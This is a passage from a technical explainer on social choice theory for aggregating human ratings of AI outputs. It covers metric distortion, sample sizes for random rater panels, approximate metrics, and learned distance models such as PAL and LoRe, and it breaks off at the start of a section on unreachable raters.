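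*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) proves that when a space has far fewer dimensions than there are people and options, almost all possible sets of rankings can fail to fit the space. Real people's rankings are not random, so this doesn't show that a low-dimensional model of their tastes must be wrong. But it does matter for the guarantee that depends on the dimension of the space instead of the number of options, because developers can't assume that a metric with few dimensions fits their raters' rankings, even though some metric always does.

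### Raters whose preferences run in a circle

Any set of rankings is consistent with some metric, but pairwise choices may not be. If a rater prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, then the cost of a to that rater would have to be lower than itself. No costs fit these choices, even if the costs don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so cycles are a problem for any version of social cost, including the one based on utilities.

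*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* suggests that circular preferences can arise when one test mixes different motives. A rater might prefer a to b for accuracy, b to c for tone, and c to a for length. The article reports that analyses of human and animal choices have found such circles to be relatively rare. It proposes reporting the share of circular triples as a check on the quality of a ranking, and developers could do the same for any rater who compares all three pairs among three outputs.

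Data on crowd workers who compared documents for search queries also suggest that circular preferences are rare. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), 96% of triples were consistent when workers had to pick a winner, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. The 96% figure is for judgements pooled across workers, but an earlier study that the paper cites found that at least 98% of triples from a single judge were consistent.

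When workers could declare a tie, only 75% of triples were consistent. This figure overstates the problem, because chains of clear preferences were consistent even more often than in the data without ties. A rater who ties A with B and B with C often doesn't tie A with C. This is compatible with distances, since a rater may be unable to tell a distance of 1.0 from 1.1, or 1.1 from 1.2, and still notice the difference between 1.0 and 1.2.

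A group's majority votes can form a cycle even when its members' judgements are distances. Suppose one rater ranks three outputs a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example, the Condorcet paradox, to show that no reward model can reproduce some groups' majority preferences, even if every individual has a consistent ranking. Metric distortion still applies here. If each rater's first, second and third choices have costs of 1, 1.5 and 2, all three outputs have a social cost of 4.5, so any of them is an optimal choice.

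If raters really do have circular preferences, developers could treat the circles as noise, or stop modelling costs and model the pairwise choices directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does the second, with a preference model that scores pairs of outputs and can represent circles. Developers can still use such a model to find which outputs win most often, but not which output has the lowest social cost.

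### Scores on a fixed scale

Numerical scores can violate the metric assumption even when every rater is consistent. Any two raters and two outputs give four costs, and Kempe's version of the triangle inequality requires that none of them be greater than the sum of the other three. In the earlier example with Ann and Bo, this condition fails if Ann's cost for reply x is 10 and the other three costs are 1 each.

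But the result of the test depends on where the scale starts. If we add 3.5 to all four costs, Ann's cost for x becomes 13.5 and the other three add up to 13.5, so the costs just pass the test. This doesn't change anyone's preferences or the difference between any two of a rater's costs. Rating scales don't usually define what a cost of zero means. A five-star scale could stand for costs from 0 to 4, which may fail the test, or for costs from 3 to 7, which always pass because the largest possible cost is 7 and the other three add up to at least 9.

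This gives a general way to apply the main theorem to scores that aren't distances. Suppose all costs lie between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each puts them between 1 and 2, where they always fit a metric, and the panel's choice stays the same. If ā(x) is the population's average original cost for x, the theorem says that the panel's choice x and the best option y satisfy, on average over the draw,

1 + ā(x) ≤ (1 + ε)(1 + ā(y))

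Since ā(y) is at most 1, the average cost of the panel's choice is at most 2ε above the best possible. The drawback is that the guarantee now bounds a difference instead of a ratio.

A direct argument needs far fewer raters and no metric at all. (It is a derivation from standard results, not a result in the papers.) Each person's cost difference between two options lies between −1 and 1. If x wins, its true average disadvantage is no larger than the panel's error in estimating it. With m options, the expected size of the largest such error is at most √(2 ln m / k), so

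k = 2 ln m / η²

raters are enough for an expected loss of at most η. For five options, 81 raters keep the loss below 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale and 322 keep it below 0.1, which is 0.4 stars on a five-star scale. For a loss of 0.2, the detour through the main theorem requires ε = 0.1, for which even the sharper calculation gave 2,100 raters.

For many decisions about a chatbot's style, a guarantee to within 0.4 stars may be enough for a developer. But it allows small differences in the average even when they reflect serious problems for a few people. If one person in 10,000 gives an output the worst possible score and everyone else is perfectly happy, the average cost is 0.0001. An output that makes everyone perfectly happy has an average cost of 0, and choosing either one would satisfy the guarantee.

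### Distances with a longer detour rule

Many costs could be close to distances without obeying the triangle inequality exactly. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, point out that the inequality may fail if people's costs grow faster than distance, or if they care about something the distance leaves out, such as whether they trust a candidate. They add that it can be hard to detect in advance whether the metric structure holds. The inequality could fail in either of these ways with chatbots. For example, a user may barely notice a slightly too formal reply but be four times as annoyed by one twice as far from the tone they wanted.

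Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, study ρ-approximate metrics, which relax the inequality to

d(a, b) ≤ ρ(d(a, c) + d(c, b))

A ρ-approximate metric with ρ = 1 is an ordinary metric. With ρ = 2, a direct route may be up to twice as long as a detour. Raising distances to a power p ≥ 1 gives ρ = 2^(p−1), so squared Euclidean distance is a 2-approximate metric. Functions that grow more slowly than distance, such as its square root, are still metrics, so they cause no difficulty.

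In the example with Ann and Bo, Ann's cost for x can be at most 3 under an ordinary metric, 9 under squared Euclidean distance, and 10 under a general 2-approximate metric. The 9 occurs when Ann, y, Bo and x lie in that order on a line, one unit apart. If Ann's cost is 10, then ρ must be at least 2 for the entire population, even if everybody else's costs fit an ordinary metric. A single ρ is therefore a rather pessimistic summary of how far people's judgements are from distances.

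Anagnostides and colleagues first consider rules that see everyone's full ranking, and prove that no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee a distortion below ρ² + ρ + 1. The proof again uses a tied vote. At ρ = 2, suppose a's supporters sit almost exactly on a, and b's supporters have a cost of 1 for both outputs. The relaxed inequality allows a's supporters to have a cost of 6 for b, whereas an ordinary metric would allow only 2. If the rule picks b, the average cost is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, compared with about 0.5 for a, so the ratio is 7.

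Plurality Matching, the rule with the best possible guarantee of 3 for ordinary metrics, has a distortion of at most 2ρ² + ρ. With the relaxed inequality, the earlier one-line proof for a person i, their partner j and j's favourite f becomes

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, f) ≤ ρd(i, y) + ρ²(d(j, y) + d(j, f)) ≤ ρd(i, y) + 2ρ²d(j, y)

Adding this up over all pairs gives the bound. At ρ = 1 it equals the lower bound of 3. At ρ = 2 it is 10, and the paper leaves open where between 7 and 10 the best achievable guarantee lies.

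For squared Euclidean distance, the lower bound is 5.83. The worst case is again a tied vote, with a at 0 on a line and b at 2. The people who vote for b are at 1, midway between them, and the people who vote for a are at −0.41, slightly past a on the side away from b. Moving a's voters there from 0 raises their squared distance to a from 0 to only 0.17, but raises their squared distance to b from 4 to 5.83. With ordinary distances, the same move would lower the ratio.

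Given a set of ballots and a value of ρ, a linear program can still find the option with the lowest worst-case ratio. A developer who is unsure about the metric assumption could run it with ρ = 1, 1.5 and 2 to see whether the recommended output changes.

### Small panels keep a constant guarantee

These results assume that the whole population votes. For panels whose members know their own costs, the guarantees have to be worked out afresh. (The derivations for panels from here to the end of the section are not in the papers.)

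The proof that a random panel's expected distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n carries over easily. Let D be the distance between the panel's choice x and the best option y, and let A be the panel's average cost for y. The relaxed inequality gives D ≤ 2ρA instead of D ≤ 2A, and each person off the panel now has a cost for x of at most ρ times the sum of D and their cost for y. The other steps are unchanged, so the expected distortion is at most

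k/n + (1 − k/n)(2ρ² + ρ)

Caragiannis and colleagues' bound weakens gradually as judgements become less like distances. At ρ = 1, the bound is 3 − 2k/n. In a large population, sampling even one rater at random guarantees an expected distortion of at most about 3.5 if ρ = 1.1, or 10 if ρ = 2.

### One distant person can break the near-perfect guarantee

The proof of the 1 + ε guarantee doesn't carry over. It relies on the fact that nobody's costs for two options can differ by more than the distance between the options. Under the relaxed inequality, someone far from x and y can have very different costs for them, even if x and y are close together.

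Put n − 1 people exactly on option x, and let option y be one unit away. The last person is at distance R from y and ρR from x. This obeys the relaxed inequality, since ρR is less than ρ(R + 1). The social costs are

SC(x) = ρR and SC(y) = R + n − 1

When R is very large, y is the better option because it is so much better for the distant person. A panel that includes this person chooses y, but any other panel chooses x. The distant person misses the panel with probability 1 − k/n, so as R grows the expected distortion approaches

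1 + (ρ − 1)(1 − k/n)

For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, ρ = 1.5 and R = 1,000,000. Option x has a social cost of 1.5 million, and option y about 1 million. A panel of 100 leaves out the distant person 90% of the time, so its expected distortion is about 1.45. Lowering the expected distortion to about 1.1 would take a panel of 800. In a country of 50 million, the same reduction would take 40 million raters.

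The next table compares the guarantees for different values of ρ when the panel is a very small part of the population.

| ρ | No deterministic ranking rule can guarantee less than | Plurality Matching guarantees at most | A random panel that knows its costs guarantees at most | No small fraction of the population can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 1.1 |
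| 1.5 | 4.75 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The true limit for a large panel lies between the last two columns. If ρ is only 1.05, the example doesn't rule out a guarantee of 1.1, but it doesn't prove one either.

In this example, y is better only if the distant person's extra dislike of x outweighs everyone else's preferences combined. With a million people and ρ = 1.5, that person's cost has to be about two million times the cost an ordinary person would bear if y won. A small group could have the same effect with less extreme costs, but only if it were rare enough for most panels to miss. Some readers may also feel that x is the right choice when 999 out of 1,000 people prefer it, and that adding up costs is the mistake. But if developers want to minimise total cost, and people like the distant person may exist, sampling a small part of the population can't guarantee a near-perfect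 choice.

### Why squared distances are much easier

The 1 + ε guarantee holds for squared Euclidean distance, even though this is a 2-approximate metric and the table seems to allow the guarantee to fail for such metrics. The number of raters needed doesn't depend on the number of options.

A distant person is less of a problem here because the ratio of their costs for two nearby options is close to 1. At distances of 1,000 and 1,001, the squared costs are 1,000,000 and 1,002,001, a difference of 2,001 but only 0.2%. Anyone distant enough to swing the comparison also adds so much to both social costs that the choice hardly affects their ratio. In the previous example, the ratio of the distant person's two costs stayed at ρ however far away they were.

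The proof uses a fact about centroids, or average positions, that researchers rely on to sort data into clusters. Let μ be the population's centroid and V the average squared distance from it. Jaiswal, Kumar and Sen (2012), in *A simple D^2-sampling based PTAS for k-means and other Clustering Problems*, state the fact as a lemma, which implies that the population's average cost for an option x is

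V + ‖x − μ‖²

V is the same for every option, so the best option y is the one closest to μ. Likewise, the panel chooses the option closest to its own centroid, μ_P. The problem therefore reduces to how well μ_P approximates μ.

1. Let e be the distance between the two centroids. For a uniform panel of k people, the average of e² is at most V/k.
2. The panel's choice x is at least as close to μ_P as y is, so its distance from μ is at most ‖y − μ_P‖ + e.
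3. Write a for the distance from y to μ and v for V/k. Squaring the distance in step 2 and averaging over the draw shows that the expected average cost of x is at most V + a² + 2v + 2√(v(a² + v)).
4. The average cost of y is V + a². Dividing by it and taking the worst combination of V and a gives an expected distortion of at most 1 + 1/(√k − 1) for panels of four or more, and 1 + 4/k for smaller ones.

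So (1 + 1/ε)² raters are enough when ε is at most 1.

| Raters | Expected distortion with squared Euclidean distance, for any number of options |
|---|---|
| 1 | At most 5 |
| 3 | At most 2.33 |
| 10 | At most 1.46 |
| 121 | At most 1.10 |
| 2,601 | At most 1.02 |

These limits can't be improved in general. In a space with enough dimensions, every possible panel can have its own option on the far side of its centroid, and the ratio then approaches the limit as the population grows.

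With ordinary distances and an unlimited number of options, the worst case stays just below 3 until the panel makes up a sizeable part of the population, but with squared Euclidean distances, 121 raters bring it down to 1.1. Structure other than the triangle inequality can therefore also make small panels reliable, and ρ alone is a poor guide to how many raters a developer needs.

Taking the options one at a time gives a much weaker result. The variance of people's cost differences between x and y is at most 4D²V, where D is now the ordinary distance between the two options. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its mean, then shows that m(64/ε² + 16/ε) raters are enough. For five options and ε = 0.1, that is 32,800 raters instead of 121. This bound also grows in proportion to m, so on its own it would leave open whether a number logarithmic in m is enough.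 The centroid argument shows that the number of raters doesn't need to grow with m at all.

Developers need even fewer raters if they can produce an output at any point in the space instead of choosing from a list. The panel's ideal output is then the centroid of the raters' ideal points, and the expected distortion is at most 1 + 1/k, so ten raters are enough for 1.1. Inaba, Katoh and Imai proved essentially this result in 1994, and clustering papers such as *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (2026) still use it. Nobody can yet produce a chatbot reply by specifying its coordinates, but choosing a numerical setting such as the typical length of a reply comes close. If people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the setting and their ideal, the average of ten raters' ideal settings is a good choice.

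The guarantee assumes that the square roots of people's costs are Euclidean distances, which is a strong assumption. In the example with Ann and Bo, a cost of 10 would violate it. Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis by Henry and Mourifié suggesting that the Euclidean model doesn't fit real voting data, and several researchers who prefer to add up the distances along each dimension. It is unclear whether ratings of AI outputs would fit the model any better.

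### What if costs have no structure?

Voting rules that work very well when costs are distances can work very badly for other costs. Gkatzelis and colleagues show that Plurality Matching's distortion can grow in proportion to the size of the population when distances are replaced with utilities that add up to 1 for each person.

A small version of their example has 1,000 people and three outputs. 499 people rank b first, a second and c last, and another 499 rank c first, a second and b last. The last two people rank a first, and one of them puts b last while the other puts c last. Plurality Matching rejects b because each of the 500 people who rank it last needs a different partner whose favourite is b, and only 499 people have b as their favourite. It rejects c for the same reason and picks a. If costs are distances, a is at most three times as bad as the best output. But the 998 people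 who rank b or c first may get all their utility from their favourite and none from a, while the two who rank a first are nearly indifferent among all three outputs. Then b has about 750 times as much total utility as a.

Gkatzelis and colleagues designed two rules that avoid this. Both keep metric distortion below a constant. For utilities that add up to 1, the deterministic rule, Pruned Plurality Veto, has distortion of order m², and the randomised rule, Truncated Harmonic, has distortion of order √m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Up to that factor, each rule's distortion grows as slowly as that of any rule of its kind in both settings. A developer who has full rankings but doubts the metric assumption could use one of these rules as a safeguard. If people name only their top few options, a rule that does well for distances may have to do worse for utilities than the best rule for utilities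 would.

If costs have no limits, a panel can't guarantee anything, even if its members report their costs exactly. Suppose 999 people have a cost of 0 for x and 1 for y, while one person has a cost of a billion for x and 0 for y. The social cost of x is about a million times that of y. A panel of 100 people misses that one person 90% of the time and then chooses x, so the average ratio is about 900,000. A panel of 999 still misses that person once in 1,000 draws, for an average ratio of about 1,000. Replacing the billion with a large enough number makes these ratios as large as we like.

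AI outputs could plausibly have costs like these. A reply to a medical question may help almost everyone but be dangerous for people with a rare condition. If one person in 100,000 has the condition, a sample needs about 300,000 random raters to have a 95% chance of including anyone who has it, and that person would also have to recognise the danger.

The metric assumption rules out such cases. If even one person is perfectly content with two replies, the triangle inequality puts the replies at the same point, so nobody else can prefer one to the other. The main theorem therefore offers no protection against rare but severe harms that most people would never notice. Developers have to look for those in other ways, such as asking doctors or recruiting people with the condition.

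## What if the distances are learned by a model?

Nobody can observe how far a person is from a chatbot's reply, but a model can estimate it. The model represents each output as a vector, infers a vector for each rater from their past choices, and computes a score from the two. If a list of outputs is too long for a panel to judge in full, the model can fill in the missing judgements, but its errors affect the panel's choice.

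### Distances, cosines and inner products

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model from the psychologist Clyde Coombs's 1950 idea that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A pretrained language or image model represents each option as a vector, and a small neural network transforms these vectors so that the distances match people's choices. Each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototype points, so the model can find a new rater's ideal point by estimating a few weights.

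If a person's cost is the Euclidean distance between two vectors, the triangle inequality always holds, even if the model assigned the vectors at random, so it is no evidence that the costs are right. One version of PAL instead uses squared distances, which can violate the triangle inequality. By the bound in the previous section, a random panel of 121 raters still keeps expected distortion at 1.1 or less with these costs, for any number of options.

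The other version of PAL uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. It violates the triangle inequality too. Take three vectors pointing at 0°, 45° and 90°. Each 45° step has a cosine distance of 0.29, but the direct distance from the first to the last is 1. Halving every cost leaves all ratios unchanged, so 121 raters are again enough for 1.1.

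Many reward models compute the reward as an inner product, v·φ(x), where v is the rater's vector and φ(x) is the output's. Subtracting the reward from a constant gives a cost. Whether this cost obeys the triangle inequality depends on the constant and on how the vectors are scaled. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* uses vectors whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to 1, so the cost 1 − v·φ(x) obeys the inequality. If the vectors have length 1 instead, the same formula is the cosine distance, which doesn't obey it.

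Inner products are closer to distances than they look. Suppose no output's vector is longer than R. Give every output an extra coordinate that brings its length up to exactly R, and give every rater a zero in that position. The inner products stay the same, and

½‖φ(x) − v‖² = ½(R² + ‖v‖²) − v·φ(x)

For any one rater, the first term on the right is the same for every output. A panel that maximises total reward therefore chooses the same output as a panel that minimises total squared distance. If R and the lengths of the raters' vectors are all 1, the squared-distance bound applies to the cost 1 − v·φ(x). With 121 random raters, the expected loss in average reward is then at most a tenth of the gap between 1 and the best achievable average. (This argument is not in the papers.)

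| Score | Does the cost obey the triangle inequality? | Guarantee for a random panel if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Always | 1 + ε with order ε⁻² ln(m/ε) raters |
| Squared distance or cosine distance | Not in general | 1 + ε with (1 + 1/ε)² raters, for ε up to 1 |
| Inner product | Depends on the constant and the scaling | A small loss in average reward, but not a small ratio of rewards |

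### How much do errors in the distances matter?

Let d be a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and let t(i, x) be person i's true cost for output x. Suppose that for every person and output,

d(i, x) ≤ t(i, x) ≤ λd(i, x)

The units of the learned distance d don't affect the panel's choice, so λ is the largest ratio of true cost to learned distance, divided by the smallest such ratio. Developers first fit d and then draw a panel uniformly at random. The panel picks the output x with the lowest total learned distance. Let y be the output with the lowest true social cost.

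1. The true social cost of x is at most λ times its learned social cost.
2. By Theorem 4, the expected learned social cost of x is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible, and so at most 1 + ε times that of y.
3. The learned social cost of y is at most its true social cost.

The expected distortion is therefore at most λ(1 + ε). This result is not in the papers. The same proof works when the true costs are squared distances or cosines, with the sampling bound for that type of cost.

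More raters reduce ε but not λ. Suppose everyone's learned distance is 1 for x and slightly more for y, while their true costs are λ for x and slightly over 1 for y. Then even a panel of the whole population picks x, which is about λ times worse than y.

The proof uses only social costs, so errors about individuals are harmless if they cancel in the totals. But errors in the same direction for most people don't cancel. For example, if the vectors don't encode factual mistakes, the model will underestimate almost everyone's dislike of a fluent but wrong reply.

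Here is a case with two outputs in which the model underestimates how much people dislike output a.

| Group | Share | Learned distance to a | Learned distance to b | True cost of a | True cost of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 2 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.54 | 2.6 |

The true costs are between 1 and 1.5 times the learned distances, so λ is 1.5. By the learned distances, a is better, but its true social cost is 1.36 times that of b. With one random rater, the true social cost of the chosen output averages 1.22 times that of b, because 40% of the time the rater comes from group 2 and picks b. The average rises to 1.27 with 11 raters and 1.35 with 101. Adding raters makes the outcome worse here because a larger panel is more likely to pick a, which is better only by the learned distances.

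### Why accurate predictions don't make λ small

The model in this example predicts every comparison correctly, since group 1 prefers a and group 2 prefers b. If group 2's true cost for a were 4,500 instead of 4.5, the model's accuracy would still be 100%, because comparisons reveal the order of a person's costs. But λ depends on the ratios of those costs, so it would be 1,500.

Low accuracy doesn't imply a large λ either. If all true costs lie between 1 and 1.1, a model that sets every distance to 1 predicts comparisons no better than a coin toss, but its λ is at most 1.1.

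Choice probabilities contain more information than the choices alone, but in the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of one rater's rewards leaves every probability unchanged. So *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility. (A calibrated model is one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.) With squared distances, moving a rater's ideal point at right angles to the space that contains the outputs adds the same constant to its squared distance from every output, so the move cannot be detected from comparisons.

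The missing constant cancels out when the panel compares two outputs, so it doesn't affect the panel's choice. In this respect λ overstates the effect of the model's errors. If the model's average cost difference between any two outputs is within η of the truth, its errors add at most η to the average cost of the panel's choice, on top of the sampling error.

However, comparisons can't guarantee accurate reward differences. A rater who answers the same way every time may feel strongly or may read carefully, and a fitted Bradley–Terry model treats both as a large difference in reward. If the careful readers have mild preferences, the model gives those preferences too much weight, even when it predicts the probability of every choice correctly.

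A developer could check the totals directly by asking a new random sample of raters how much they dislike each output on a shortlist. But a sample large enough for this check could choose the output without the model. The check is worthwhile only if the developer will also use the model to evaluate many other outputs, and its errors may be larger on those.

### When the panel's own votes train the model

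Theorem 4 assumes the distances are fixed before the panel is drawn. If developers fit the distances to the panel's votes, the distances depend on which panel was drawn, so step 2 of the proof fails. The model can then fit chance patterns in that panel's votes.

Suppose ten raters compare two outputs, and the model searches 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about the raters for one that matches all ten votes. If each fact is an independent coin toss for each rater, the chance of finding a perfect match is about 62%. A model that locates people by this fact would fit the ten votes perfectly but predict other people's votes no better than chance.

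The model's errors do limited damage if the true costs are distances. Suppose that, for any panel that might be drawn, the model estimates the members' costs for every output to within a factor of λ. Then the cost of the panel's choice to its own members is at most λ times that of the population's best option. The earlier argument for ranking rules still applies, so expected distortion is at most λ plus a sampling error that shrinks as the panel grows. This extension is not in the papers either. But a good fit to the panel's votes doesn't show that λ is small, because the factor must also hold for outputs that the members never compared.

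It is safer to train the shared parts of the model on one group of raters and then draw a new panel. The new members still have to answer some questions so the model can locate them. This doesn't invalidate the theorem, because each member's location depends only on their own answers, not on who else is on the panel.

### Guarantees that depend on the dimension

Much of the theory of RLHF assumes linear utilities, meaning that a person's utility for an output is the inner product of the person's weights and the output's features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that utility only has to be linear in the chosen features. For example, if people like longer replies up to a point, adding the square of the length as a feature can make their utility linear in the features.

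*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* studies how well rankings can be used to choose an output under this assumption. The whole population ranks all the outputs, and distortion is a ratio of average utilities, as it was for noisy comparisons. As above, each vector has d non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. Each person's vector must also be a weighted average of the outputs' vectors, so some mixture of the outputs provides what that person wants.

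One deterministic rule, Maximum Coordinate Plurality, finds the output with the highest value in each coordinate and holds a plurality vote among these finalists. The proof that its distortion is at most d³ is short:

1. Every person has some coordinate of at least 1/d. Since the person's vector is an average of the outputs' vectors, the finalist for that coordinate also has at least 1/d there.
2. Each person therefore gets a utility of at least 1/d² from their favourite finalist.
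3. There are at most d finalists, so the winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the population. Its average utility is at least 1/d³, and no output's average can exceed 1.

No deterministic rule can do better than order d². Randomised rules can reach order √d, the best possible, if they can use the outputs' vectors. The rule that does this runs one of two lotteries, chosen with equal probability. One gives every person an expected utility of at least 1/d. The other draws a group of √d outputs and picks one of them at random. The groups are drawn so that, for any rival output, on average at most n/√d people prefer the rival to every member of the group. Without the vectors, the best known guarantee for a randomised rule is of order d.

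None of these bounds depends on the number of outputs, so adding a hundred near-copies of a chatbot's reply doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the dimension, d, can also be large. The proof for the randomised rule gives a limit of 2√d, which is 8 for 16 dimensions and 128 for 4,096. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,096-dimensional vectors from a reward model.

These limits are consistent with the metric results, because the limits concern a ratio of utilities and the metric results concern a ratio of costs. The cost 1 − v·φ(x) obeys the triangle inequality, so one random rater's favourite has an expected metric distortion below 3. The paper shows that the same method's utility distortion is at least of order d. When all utilities are small, a low metric distortion guarantees very little. For example, if the best output has an average utility of 0.09 and another has 0, their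 average costs are 0.91 and 1. The cost ratio is only 1.1, although the second output is worthless to everyone.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik found that their rules did better on real rankings than in the theoretical worst case. They tested the rules on film ratings and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. For each set of rankings, they computed the worst ratio over all utilities consistent with it. This ratio fell as they added dimensions, whereas the theoretical worst case rises.

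### One comparison from each person

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* addresses the sampling problem in a model where each person has a preference vector θ of length 1, and their utility for an output with vector φ is θ·φ. The output's average utility is θ̄·φ, where θ̄ is the average of everyone's preference vectors. Anyone who knows θ̄ can therefore find the output with the highest average utility on any list.

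To estimate θ̄, developers ask each sampled person to compare two outputs, chosen so that the direction q from the second output's vector to the first's is random. A person with vector θ prefers the first output whenever q is within 90° of θ. These directions fill half a sphere, and their average points along θ. Adding up the directions from everyone who preferred the first output and rescaling the sum therefore gives an estimate of θ̄.

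A sample of order d ln(1/δ)/ε² people is enough to estimate θ̄ to within ε with probability 1 − δ. If no output's vector is longer than 1, the chosen output's average utility is then within 2ε of the best output's. As with the distortion bounds, the number of people needed doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

The constants are manageable. If a no counts as a yes to the opposite direction, πd/(2ε²) people give a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most ε. The table uses ε = 0.1. (These constants are not in the paper.)

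| Dimensions | People needed for θ̄ if their full vectors are known | People needed for θ̄ with one comparison each | People needed for one given output of length 1 with one comparison each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 2,500 | 157 |
| 100 | 100 | 15,700 | 157 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 643,000 | 157 |

The last column doesn't grow because the error in θ̄ is spread over all d directions, and only a small part of it lies along any given output. So a developer with a short list of outputs needs far fewer people than one who wants a guarantee for every possible output. But an error of 0.1 may be too large to be useful in a high-dimensional space, since two unrelated unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016.

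Earlier, collecting one noisy comparison per rater left a loss that adding more raters could not remove. Here the loss disappears because the utilities of different outputs are related. If someone barely prefers b to a, their vector is almost at right angles to the difference between a and b. Similar people's answers to comparisons in other directions show where that vector points. Setting every vector's length to 1 also rules out a group that cares far more than everyone else about everything.

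The method requires a known set of features in which utilities are linear, and a pair of outputs for every possible direction. Adding features makes linearity more plausible but increases the number of people needed. If a developer starts with 100 features and adds all their squares and pairwise products, the total rises to 5,150, and estimating θ̄ takes about 50 times as many people.

One comparison per person also can't show how much people disagree. If half the population has the vector θ and the other half has −θ, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever θ is, so the answers don't show which outputs divide people. Asking each person for two comparisons solves this. Developers can then penalise an output for unequal utilities, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the utilities' standard deviation from their average. On the order of d ln(d/δ)/ε² people are enough, but the error is now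 proportional to √ε, so halving it takes about 16 times as many people.

Two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, but the sample sizes proven to be enough are enormous. For the third moment, which describes how lopsided the distribution is, the bound grows as (d + 1)¹¹. With d = 16 dimensions, that is thousands of times the world's population. With three comparisons per person, the bound grows only as d², apart from a logarithmic factor. One graded comparison per person, which asks whether an output is better by more than a set amount, also determines the distribution for almost any cut-off, but how many people this takes is an open question.

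Some preferences can't be described using only the features of single outputs. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who care about how a system behaves overall. For instance, a person may want a chatbot to criticise all political parties equally often, so their approval of one critical reply depends on the chatbot's other replies. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons about single cases can miss such priorities entirely. They also consider people who are torn between two priorities and may answer arbitrarily if they have to choose. In their simulations, letting these people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

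### Do distance models fit people's ratings?

Studies that fit distance-based models to ratings of AI outputs report how well the models predict comparisons. Good predictions can't show that λ is small, but if a model predicts poorly, developers have little reason to trust its distances.

The 2024 version of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues) tested squared distances on people's choices between AI-written summaries. The 2025 version compared squared distances with cosines on choices between AI-generated images. Bose and colleagues compared PAL with their own method, LoRe, which gives each person a weighted sum of shared reward functions, so it is an inner-product model.

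| Study | Judgements | PAL | Other personalised model | One reward model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | AI images | 69.3% (squared distance) | 71.1% (PAL with cosines) | 71.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | AI summaries | 59.3–59.7% (squared distance) | 61.7% | |
| Bose and colleagues | AI summaries, 40 raters | 64.5% | 65.6% (LoRe) | 60.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | Chatbot replies, raters in the training data | 70.8% | 71.0% (LoRe) | 64.0% |
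| Bose and colleagues | Chatbot replies, new raters | 59.0% | 71.0% (LoRe) | 61.0% |

In the first four rows, the distance-based or ideal-point model is at most about two percentage points behind the other personalised model. Little of this gap can be attributed to the metric assumption. PAL's cosine version also lets the ideal point change with the prompt, and its score can be rewritten as a squared distance. The competing method in the second row used a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, while PAL trained 594,000 parameters on top of a much smaller model. Bose and colleagues report a single figure for PAL without separating its two versions.

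*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a larger gap. As a distance model, PAL scored 56% to 61%, depending on how many answers each user provided, which the paper calls significantly lower than the score of its own weighted sum of rewards. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested PAL's cosine score alongside both weighted-sum methods, using models of about the same size. All three did worse than the paper's own method, but the test measured how closely generated text matched a reference text and used no ratings.

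PAL's most impressive result is the 92.8% accuracy on summaries reported in the 2025 version. It is not evidence about raters, because the preferences in that dataset come from summary length, with one group always preferring the longer summary and the other the shorter. In the image training data, raters agreed on 94% of the pairs that several people judged, which leaves little disagreement for a distance model to explain. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to raters are one reason they agreed so often.

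A freshly drawn panel consists of people the model has never seen, so the results for new raters matter most. Bose and colleagues used the PRISM data, with 643 raters for training, another 643 for testing, and about four comparisons to locate each new rater. PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 59.0% on new raters, below that of a single reward model for everyone, while LoRe's stayed at 71.0%. Giving PAL more comparisons per new rater helped only a little. Developers should therefore test learned distances on raters left out of training before using them for a random panel.

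## What if the raters are not a uniform sample, or judge many prompts?

If recruiters can't reach part of the population, hiring more raters from the rest doesn't make up for the missing people. The possible loss depends on how many people are missing and how much their tastes differ from everyone else's. Having many prompts is less of a problem. The guarantee on expected cost holds even if one panel judges all of them, but the panel's mistakes on different prompts may then be correlated.

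### People the recruiters can't reach

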